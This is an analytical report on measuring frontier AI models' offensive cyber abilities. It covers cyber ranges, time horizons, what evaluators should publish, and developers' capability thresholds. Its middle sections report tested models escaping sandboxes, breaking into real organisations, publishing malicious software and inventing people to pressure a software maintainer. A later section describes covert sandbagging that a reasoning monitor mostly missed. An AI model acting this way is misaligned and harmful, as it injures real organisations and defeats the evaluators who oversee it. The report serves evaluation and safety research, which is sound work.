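The scale makes it easy to combine results from different benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to how well a model chains steps. CAISI's cyber scores in the GLM-5.2 report draw on ExploitBench, Cybench and two other benchmarks, none of which is a cyber range. UK AISI / CAISI estimated Kimi K3's position from ExploitBench alone and therefore gave it a wider margin of error. Kimi K3's full solve of The Last Ones had no effect on its score. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also have similar scores on the scale, although Opus 4.6 got further on the range.

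The formula also assumes that a stronger model has better odds on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection, though some of those reversals may be due to chance. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that some common ways of fitting such scales rank models unreliably when there are few models or when the models' abilities are unusually distributed.

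### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Designers can rate a task's difficulty by judgement, or they can measure how many people complete it or how quickly, as Irregular notes in *Introducing SOLVE*. Researchers can use completion times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. They plot the model's success against human time, fit a curve and find where it crosses 50% or 80%.

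An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, its 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Two evaluators could then report horizons of three hours and one hour for the same agent.

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated a horizon of six minutes at 50% success, doubling about every five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and ten professional experts. Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months and GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens, or 10.5 hours with 10 million. The two doubling times are close, but the horizons aren't on a common scale. Going from six minutes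 to 3.1 hours in the roughly nine months between the studies would mean a doubling about every two months, much faster than either study estimated.

The human times probably explain part of that mismatch. Peters relied heavily on first-solve times, meaning how long the first team in a competition took to solve each task, and later agreed that these reflect the fastest competitors and not a typical expert, which would make the horizons too short. First-solve times can also be too long, since teams may work on other tasks first. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions a task, "Unbreakable", whose first-solve time experts considered too long for its technical difficulty.

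AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In May 2026, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with 2.5 million tokens, so the tasks were too easy to find the model's limit. AISI later estimated that the leading models' 80% horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks.

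The token budget also changes the trend. For models released over the previous year, AISI found about 60% faster growth at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

Human time is also a weak measure of chaining. A 20-hour task might consist of 32 fairly routine steps or one very difficult exploit, and an agent could be good at one without being good at the other.

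### What a report needs to state

For other people to interpret a result on a range, the evaluator needs to publish:

- the exact model version, its safeguards, and the scaffold and tools
- where the agent started, and what its instructions revealed
- what counts as a step and as a full solve
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, how the evaluator counted tokens, and how many runs hit a limit
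- how many runs the evaluator planned, completed and excluded, and why
- the last step, cost and duration of each run, with refusals marked
- how the evaluator decided when to stop testing and checked that the solves were genuine

A list of runs would help explain, for instance, why AISI's count of full solves by GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones rose from two to three in its May post. AISI may have repeated the test, changed the setup or regraded an attempt.

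The rule for when to stop testing can bias a score considerably. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 10%, and the evaluator runs it until the first solve, then reports solves divided by runs. The reported rate will average about 26%, because an early lucky solve ends the test. It is better to stop when the estimate is precise or stable enough, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this.

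Checking solves matters most when there are few. CAISI read the logs of its Cybench runs and found four solves that used an answer or walkthrough from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. On a range with three solves in ten runs, rejecting one would lower the success rate from 30% to 20% and shift the Wilson interval to 6–51%.

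## How far do results on simulated networks carry over to real ones?

An agent's score on a simulated network may overstate or understate how well it would do on a real one. The evidence comes from tests on real systems, a few attacks on real organisations, and several accidents in which agents being tested acted outside the simulation.

### Why ranges may overstate ability

On most ranges, the designers deliberately include a route to the objective. The agent usually starts with some access to the network, so reaching the objective doesn't show that it could have broken in from outside. Most ranges also have no defenders, so an agent can scan every machine, guess passwords and repeat failed exploits without the risk of being shut out.

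How much the missing defenders matter depends on how fast real ones would react. Suppose each step of an attack has a chance d of setting off an alert, and somebody acts on an alert in time with probability r. If the steps are independent, the chance that nobody stops the attacker over n steps is

(1 − d × r)ⁿ

Suppose an agent always completes a 20-step attack on an undefended range. If each step had a 20% chance of raising an alert, the agent would finish 12% of the time against a security team that acted on half its alerts in time, and 82% of the time against one that acted on one in twenty. Equifax, whose attackers worked for about 76 days, was presumably closer to the second case. The same range score could therefore greatly overstate the agent's success rate at one company but be nearly right at another.

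Real company networks are also bigger than most ranges. Even on RangeBench, whose largest networks had only about 50 visible machines, agents did worse as the networks grew.

### Why ranges may understate ability

Evaluators usually cap the budget, use a fairly plain scaffold and run one agent at a time. Attackers, however, can pay for longer runs, put several agents on the same target, or build specialised tools, as Singer and colleagues did with Incalmo. They can also step in when an agent gets stuck.

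Attackers can often choose their target, too. A range presents one network, and an agent that can't break into it fails, but many criminals don't mind which organisation they break into. If one organisation in 1,000 has a weakness that an agent can use, an attacker who tries 9,000 of them is almost certain to find at least one (1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰ is about 99.99%). Something similar happened by accident during a test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A model that couldn't reach its simulated target scanned roughly 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application.

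Ranges rarely include people, which could bias results either way. Employees may notice an intruder, but an intruder can also deceive them.

### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges, uses current commercial and open-source products instead of a simulation. Irregular doesn't plant weaknesses in them or prescribe an attack route. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic setup. When Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol at four levels of predicted difficulty.

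| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 FrontierCyber challenges, or 38%, while its predecessor solved 34. The same model scored 100% on Irregular's short network-attack tasks. The two sets test different skills, since FrontierCyber is mostly about breaking individual products, so realism can't explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who saw only the perfect score would have overestimated how well the model does on real software. They would also have missed most of its improvement over its predecessor, which had already scored close to 100% on the network tasks.

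The predicted difficulty levels were a poor guide to how well the models performed. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. It may therefore be unsafe to assume that a network that is hard for a human to break into is also hard for a model.

Tests on real products can also be less realistic than they sound. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. On an ordinary computer, the attack would have needed a second exploit to get past the sandbox.

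GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking than its predecessor but, at 52%, no better at evading detection. If that pattern holds for full intrusions, results on undefended ranges overstate ability on a well-monitored network more for the newer model than for the older one.

Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This matters because OpenAI refers to hardened targets in defining its highest threshold for cyber ability. But the evidence is limited because there were only seven Elite challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Zero solves out of seven is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35% on challenges like these.

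The finding also seems to conflict with AISI's, since GPT-6 Astra completed the hardened network Zero Energy in every run that finished. Part of the explanation may be that the two organisations hardened different things, a single product and a network. A product is hardened when its code and settings contain no flaw an attacker can use. A network has many machines, accounts and permissions, and one overlooked combination may be enough to get through it. The models also had an unintended foothold on Zero Energy. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" in its assessment, so the two results are hard to compare more closely.

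### AISI's attack on its own platform

In a case study published in July 2026, AISI's staff had several models attack a staging copy (a duplicate used for trying out changes) of the institute's own cloud research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data or credentials that a researcher shouldn't see. The copy held no real data, but AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* notes that the weaknesses found there applied equally to the live platform.

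One model found a way to reach other users' work and data by chaining five independent steps, for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers had created this weakness by accident and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is probably the best published evidence that the chaining measured on ranges also works on a system people built for their own use.

The £150 leaves out failed attempts, which Irregular's method of calculating cost per solve would include. AISI doesn't say how many there were, but the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so the token cost was low either way. People's time was the larger expense. Of the three methods AISI tried, having a model only read the platform's source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Sorting them took experienced engineers so much work that this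 method was the most labour-intensive. The five-step attack came from the other two methods, in which models tested their ideas on the running system, in one case alongside a security researcher.

The exercise also provides some evidence about detection, because the copy had the same defences as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. In the formula above, d therefore depended heavily on which product was used. The exercise didn't measure r, because AISI doesn't describe anybody trying to stop the agents.

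Because the agent starts with a researcher's access, the test measures what a dishonest employee, or someone who had stolen an employee's account, could do. It doesn't test whether the agent could get into the network in the first place.

### What real intrusions can establish

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code agent for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. It judged that the Chinese state was sponsoring them. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each campaign. The model often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work.

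A model can do most of the work in an attack that it might not have managed alone. Suppose an attack requires ten steps, and an agent succeeds at nine of them 95% of the time and at the tenth only 20% of the time. Alone, it would complete 13% of attempts. If a person always did the hard step successfully, the pair would complete 63%, with the agent still doing nine tenths of the steps. To compare the campaign with a full solve on a range, evaluators would need to know which decisions people made and how badly the agent would have done without them.

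The second case had no human attacker. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that two models compromised four services in total. According to Anthropic, the intrusion happened during a run of CyberGym, a benchmark of skill with software vulnerabilities. The models showed an ability that CyberGym wasn't designed to measure, so a CyberGym score wouldn't have reflected the intrusion.

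One real intrusion proves that a model can break into a working organisation under some conditions, just as one full solve proves that it can finish a range. Most objections to ranges do not apply to a real intrusion, because nobody planted the weaknesses for a test and the target had its usual defences. The Hugging Face case is therefore strong evidence against the view that agents succeed only on networks built for them to attack.

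An incident is much less useful for estimating how often a model would succeed. Victims may never notice a failed attack, and attackers have no reason to publish their failures, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each success. The victims aren't a random sample either. Incidents are also a bad way to rank models. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the incident at Hugging Face, but its absence was not evidence that it was less capable than the models involved. Most public accounts come from the companies involved, which know the most about what happened but often have good reasons to withhold details.

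### Tests that reached real people and systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

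The affected runs came from three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the targets were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The internal research model that had scanned 9,000 targets stopped once it concluded that the company it had broken into was real. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes another case, from January 2026, that the first review had missed and that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar accident in one of Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models.

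AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately provided internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, which tested seven models on two ranges. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the range, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions did real-world harm.

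These accidents are some of the most direct evidence on whether skills shown in tests work on real networks. The Claude models broke into real companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. AISI's agents tried something more ambitious and failed, largely because people were paying attention. Both outcomes fit the idea that range results carry over best to systems with ordinary weaknesses and little monitoring. But the sample is tiny, and the agents came across some of their victims by chance.

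The accidents also show that tests on a range can't establish whether a model would attack a target it knew to be real. The research model stopped when it found out its target was real, so its behaviour on a range would overstate what it would do in an attack it knew to be real. A malicious user could get round this by telling the model that everything is an exercise, as Anthropic's instructions unintentionally did. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked these actions.

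In several runs from AISI's incident, a mistake in the instructions made the range look unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the task. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents did so even with correct instructions. If AISI is right, ranges with no planted route need particularly good containment, because their designers can't guarantee that a legitimate solution exists.

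The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents used them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Mythos 5 acted outside the range in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, but some of those nine may have done so because of a single earlier run. The usual confidence intervals assume independent runs, so they don't apply to these results.

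In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder set of cases from testing and everyday internal use. In some, Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

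### Testing with less internet access

Evaluators and developers responded by restricting what agents can reach. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most testing by 1 October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and changes to test design. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its top models on saved copies of web pages, and that OpenAI's own agents found holes in the new barriers when they tested them. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published in November, warns testers not to rely on instructions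 or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

People disagree about how strictly to isolate the test environment. Security experts told Alspach that the most capable models may need a completely sealed environment, because OpenAI's models got past ordinary network restrictions. Researchers quoted by the French site Developpez.com in *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet* objected that strict isolation makes tests less realistic. Both are probably right, and how much realism a test loses depends on what the agent would have used the internet for.

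An agent without internet access can't download a missing tool or look up how an unfamiliar product works, both things any real attacker would do, so its score may be too low. But it also can't find a published solution to the test, as models did in the four Cybench solves that CAISI rejected, so part of any fall in scores would be a correction. Evaluators can restore some of the legitimate help by installing tools and saving documentation beforehand, but they have to guess what the agent will need, and a small, well-chosen set of tools may give it a hint.

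Live monitoring also affects scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose an agent solves a range in three of ten runs and the monitor ends two others. The agent's success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts those two as failures and 37.5% if the evaluator excludes them. Neither figure is clearly right, because the agent might have gone on to solve the range legitimately. Excluding them could also bias the result, since the runs in which the agent is most persistent may be the most likely to trigger the monitor. The simplest solution is to report the number of stopped runs separately.

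The new rules also make it harder to follow progress over time. AISI says that open internet access had been standard in its cyber testing, but Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had none when it compared them in late 2026. The loss of internet access, as well as the better security, could help explain why Mythos 5 did much worse on Doing Life than on The Last Ones. Running an older model on an older range under the new rules would show how much difference internet access makes.

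Finally, a sealed range leaves out attacks that go through the outside world, such as tampering with software that the target downloads. Evaluators can simulate these too. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But it is hard to imitate the internet convincingly, and agents can be good at working out where they are. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent in a sealed environment identified the institute by name, despite the staff's initial attempts to prevent it. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its target is real.

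## How should results feed capability thresholds?

A developer has to decide how to protect a new model before anyone can know how it would perform against a well-defended company. A model that can't finish an easy cyber range is unlikely to beat a defended network, so easy ranges help the developer judge whether extra precautions are still unnecessary. To show that a model can beat well-defended targets, the developer has to test it on them.

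### What a threshold commits a developer to

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve of these. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members list advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

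Developers can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold, but they have to add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability.

The Critical level requires safeguards during development as well as at release, because a highly capable model could do damage inside the company building it. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. At release, it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and added a monitor that can stop a task. OpenAI had also paused some training after the intrusion at Hugging Face, so how much of Astra's delay came from the threshold is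 hard to determine.

The developer then has to test the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, such as classifiers and account bans. Still, the calculation shows why refusals alone wouldn't be enough for a model at this level.

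### Two routes to OpenAI's Critical level

A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and build working exploits for them, known as zero-day exploits. It must be able to do this without human help, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

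Different tests bear on each route, and all of them leave something out.

| Test | Route | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit | Finding the flaw, which the agent receives |
| Attacks on current products, supervised by experts | Exploit | Breadth, because each one takes so long |
| CyScenarioBench | Intrusion | Real organisations and their defenders |
| Ranges with a planted path, such as The Last Ones | Intrusion | Strong defences, and doubt about whether a route exists |
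| Zero Energy | Intrusion | Defenders and, by mistake, the initial break-in |

Either route is enough to make a model Critical, so a developer has to rule out both to show that a model isn't. A model that never finished a range could still qualify by building exploits. Kimi K3 had the opposite profile on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, so a developer needs both range and exploit tests.

OpenAI's definition also doesn't put a number on "many" systems, and it is unclear how new a "novel" strategy has to be. If an agent used only well-known techniques to find its own way through a network with no planted route, people would disagree about whether the combination was a new strategy or competent use of old ones.

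### The GPT-6 Astra decision

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, the level below Critical.

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has reached", but OpenAI tightened its internal controls straight away. This is sensible if leaving out necessary safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones. If it is 20 times as bad, for example, safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model needs them is above 5%.

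OpenAI moved to a firm designation on 1 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence in more detail. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. This doesn't show that Astra succeeds every time, because OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves code execution. A model that succeeded in only 60% of attempts on every flaw would have about a 66% chance of a perfect score on all 41.

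OpenAI also suspects that the score is too high because Astra learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that. This would be useful to a real attacker targeting an unpatched system, but it is poor evidence that the model can exploit flaws it has never seen.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. On this version, Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. With only 20 flaws, the exact success rate is uncertain. More importantly, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which it can't have memorised.

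The evidence closest to the exploit route came from long attacks on current products. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

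Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on what it called fully hardened targets. But Astra had web access in OpenAI's tests and no public internet access in Irregular's. If these conditions explain the different results, Irregular's result is better evidence of what the model can do with limited help than of the most it can do.

A browser and an operating system are only two targets, too few to count as "many". Irregular also reports successful attacks on mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI's own Sandbox Bench adds 22 challenges involving software similar to components of its internal systems, nearly all with previously unknown flaws. Astra solved ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. These results suggest the ability is broad, but OpenAI notes that its security doesn't depend on these components, because further barriers surround them. The case for the exploit route is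 therefore strong on zero-day exploits but weaker on the number of hardened critical systems.

There was less evidence for the intrusion route in September. The most relevant test in the system card was CyScenarioBench, where Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. AISI later added some of the missing evidence with its results on Zero Energy, which it judged to support the Critical designation. These results came after the release, so they did not inform the decision.

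### Ruling a capability in or out

Tests on an undefended range are better for ruling out a capability than for establishing it. A model that can break into defended networks should almost always be able to break into an undefended one, so failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. Success is weaker evidence, because many models that can break into an undefended network would still fail against real defenders.

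Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If C means that the model is capable of attacking defended targets, and the evaluator starts with even odds, then after a solve

P(C | solve) = P(solve | C) / (P(solve | C) + P(solve | not C))

The table applies this to three invented tests.

| Test | Capable model solves it | Incapable model solves it | Chance of C after a failure | Chance of C after a solve |
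|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy range, strong elicitation | 95% | 50% | 9% | 66% |
| Easy range, weak elicitation | 50% | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| Hardened range | 40% | 1% | 38% | 98% |

"Elicitation" is the effort evaluators put into getting the best performance from a model, for instance with a good scaffold and a large token budget. It matters most when the model fails. Failing the easy range lowers the chance that the model is capable from 50% to 9% if elicitation was strong, but only to 40% if it was weak, because a capable model would then often fail too. Even 9% is above the 5% at which precautions were worthwhile in the earlier example, so a developer would want to see the model fail several different tests before going without precautions.

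On the hardened range, by contrast, a solve is almost conclusive evidence that a model is capable. A failure tells us little, because even a capable model would fail more than half the time. If the network has no defenders, though, a solve doesn't show that the model can avoid detection.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculates a score for its biology tests that counts refusals as successes. On one test, Astra scored 63% by the ordinary method, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but 90% when refusals counted as successes. Cyber evaluators usually avoid the problem by switching off the safeguards, which is the better solution if the developer allows it.

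A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbagged on its cyber tests. But the result weakens any future argument that the model can't do something because it failed a test. Successes don't have this problem, because a model can't fake a working exploit when evaluators check it properly.

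Developers have also found it difficult in other areas to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It responded by writing sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less depended on the threshold judgement.

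### Other developers' cyber thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by helping attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Because the threshold depends on added harm, a model could reach it without completing any attack alone or fully solving a cyber range. If a model does fully solve a range, someone still has to estimate how much harm that ability would add to determine whether the model has reached the threshold.

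Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it publicly releases a model that has reached this level. It also recommends securing the model's weights at "Security Level 2+", which is designed to resist insiders and well-resourced criminals. It considered protection against the strongest state attackers but decided that this would probably hinder innovation too much, partly because society could respond to a theft with automated cyber defence. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

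The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate, lesser-known document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts capabilities into tiers. Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with a Californian law.

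Anthropic has also restricted models because of their cyber capabilities. It announced that Mythos-class models had become capable enough to present significant risks, and at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and providers of critical software. It then released the next model in two forms. Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 was released for general use. When Fable 5 detects a cyber task, it hands the task to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Mythos 5's score on a cyber range is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with Fable 5.

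Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must always assess the risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and divide it into tiers, including at least one beyond their models' current abilities. The code leaves the exact levels to developers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might apply the code, suggests a cyber tier for models that can solve half of the challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, without costing more than the expert.

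| Framework | Cyber threshold | How evaluators could test it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or new attacks on hardened targets | Hardened products and networks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Studies of how much a model helps attackers, with threat modelling |
| Anthropic | None in its main policy, but tiers in a separate document | Depends on the tier |
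| METR's example for the EU code | 50% success on eight-hour expert tasks | Tasks timed with human experts |

METR's example is the easiest to measure, but it leaves important choices open. AISI's 80% horizons for the leading models are 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the chance of failure were the same for each hour of work, these would correspond to 50% horizons of about 6 and 43 hours. The same models would therefore fall below the eight-hour threshold with the smaller budget and far above it with the larger one. METR specifies an "elicited" model, which favours the larger budget, but a developer would do better to state the budget in the threshold.

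### Judging a model by what it saves attackers

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed judging a model by how much it reduces the resources needed for each stage of an attack. Finding a new flaw, for example, could take specialists months, so only the best-resourced groups could mount some attacks. If a model makes such a stage much easier, more people can mount the attack, even if the model can't carry out the whole attack itself.

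The method is based on how economists measure inflation. Evaluators assemble a basket of representative attacks and identify the bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, effort or knowledge, or that are hard to repeat against many targets. They then test how much a model reduces the cost of those stages and combine the results into a "cost differential score", possibly giving more weight to the most common or most important attacks.

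Suppose an attack takes 160 hours of expert work: 100 to build an exploit, 40 to move through the network, and 20 to research the target and copy the data. A model that cuts the exploit work by 90% reduces the total to 70 hours, a saving of 56%, while the same cut to research and copying saves only 11%. After the larger saving, moving through the network accounts for more than half of the remaining work, so a test of chaining would become the most useful one to run next.

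This approach suits a threshold such as Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much a model helps. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to plan its safeguards. It considers three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, build exploits, chain steps and sustain the intrusion.

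One objection is that an average can hide the change that matters most. If a group couldn't build an exploit at any price, a percentage saving can't express the effect of a model that lets it build one. Rodriguez and colleagues recognise that some stages were impossible for less skilled attackers, and they chart the potential savings by attack type and stage as well as proposing a total. A developer could go further by setting a separate limit for each bottleneck, so that the average doesn't hide a large saving at one of them.

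A basket based on past attacks can also go out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to keep updating theirs and to include attacks they expected in future. The model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and related skills, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. In Irregular's tests 18 months later, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 100% on exploitation and 52% on evasion. The tests differed, and Rodriguez and colleagues noted that their evasion tasks needed fewer exact steps in a row. Still, an evaluator who kept treating exploitation as the main bottleneck would have missed that evasion was now the harder stage for the model.

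Adding up the savings from separate stages also leaves out the work of connecting them. The 50 challenges have this weakness, but the framework doesn't require testing stages separately. Evaluators could measure the cost of a whole attack on a cyber range and compare it with the sum of its stages. If an agent needs $20 for the stages when each starts from a prepared position, but $100 for the complete attack, the other $80 goes to finding the route, keeping track of it and recovering from mistakes. If that difference shrank from one model to the next, it would be useful evidence of better chaining.

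The costs are hard to measure. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measures such as the time saved relative to a person, but their main published results are success rates (12 of 50 challenges solved, and 209 of 1,270 attempts). The proposed measures require studies of people with different levels of skill, which are slow and expensive. For an autonomous agent, evaluators can at least report the cost per solve, but they still need a human figure for comparison.

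Attacks could also become cheaper without causing more harm if defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using their framework to measure how much cost a defence adds for attackers. That would help compare defences, but it wouldn't show whether defenders can afford them or will install them in time. A cost score can therefore inform a judgement about harm but can't replace it.

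### Saturated tests and safety margins

As models improve, the tests that are best at ruling out a capability are the first to stop working. Once every strong model passes an easy range, the range can no longer show that a strong model lacks the capability. For this reason, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess whether models had reached its High capability threshold. The replacements include tests built on new or unpublished vulnerabilities, which are harder to saturate and less likely to be in the training data.

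When evaluators replace a test, they can't track progress from the old version to the new one unless they run some of the same models on both. OpenAI did this by giving its new tests to GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Astra.

Developers also need warning before a model crosses a threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the real ones to flag models that might cross the real thresholds before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the real threshold, the company may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the alert was set too low, but it also lets the company explain away a warning. Publishing each change and the reason for it would reduce that risk.

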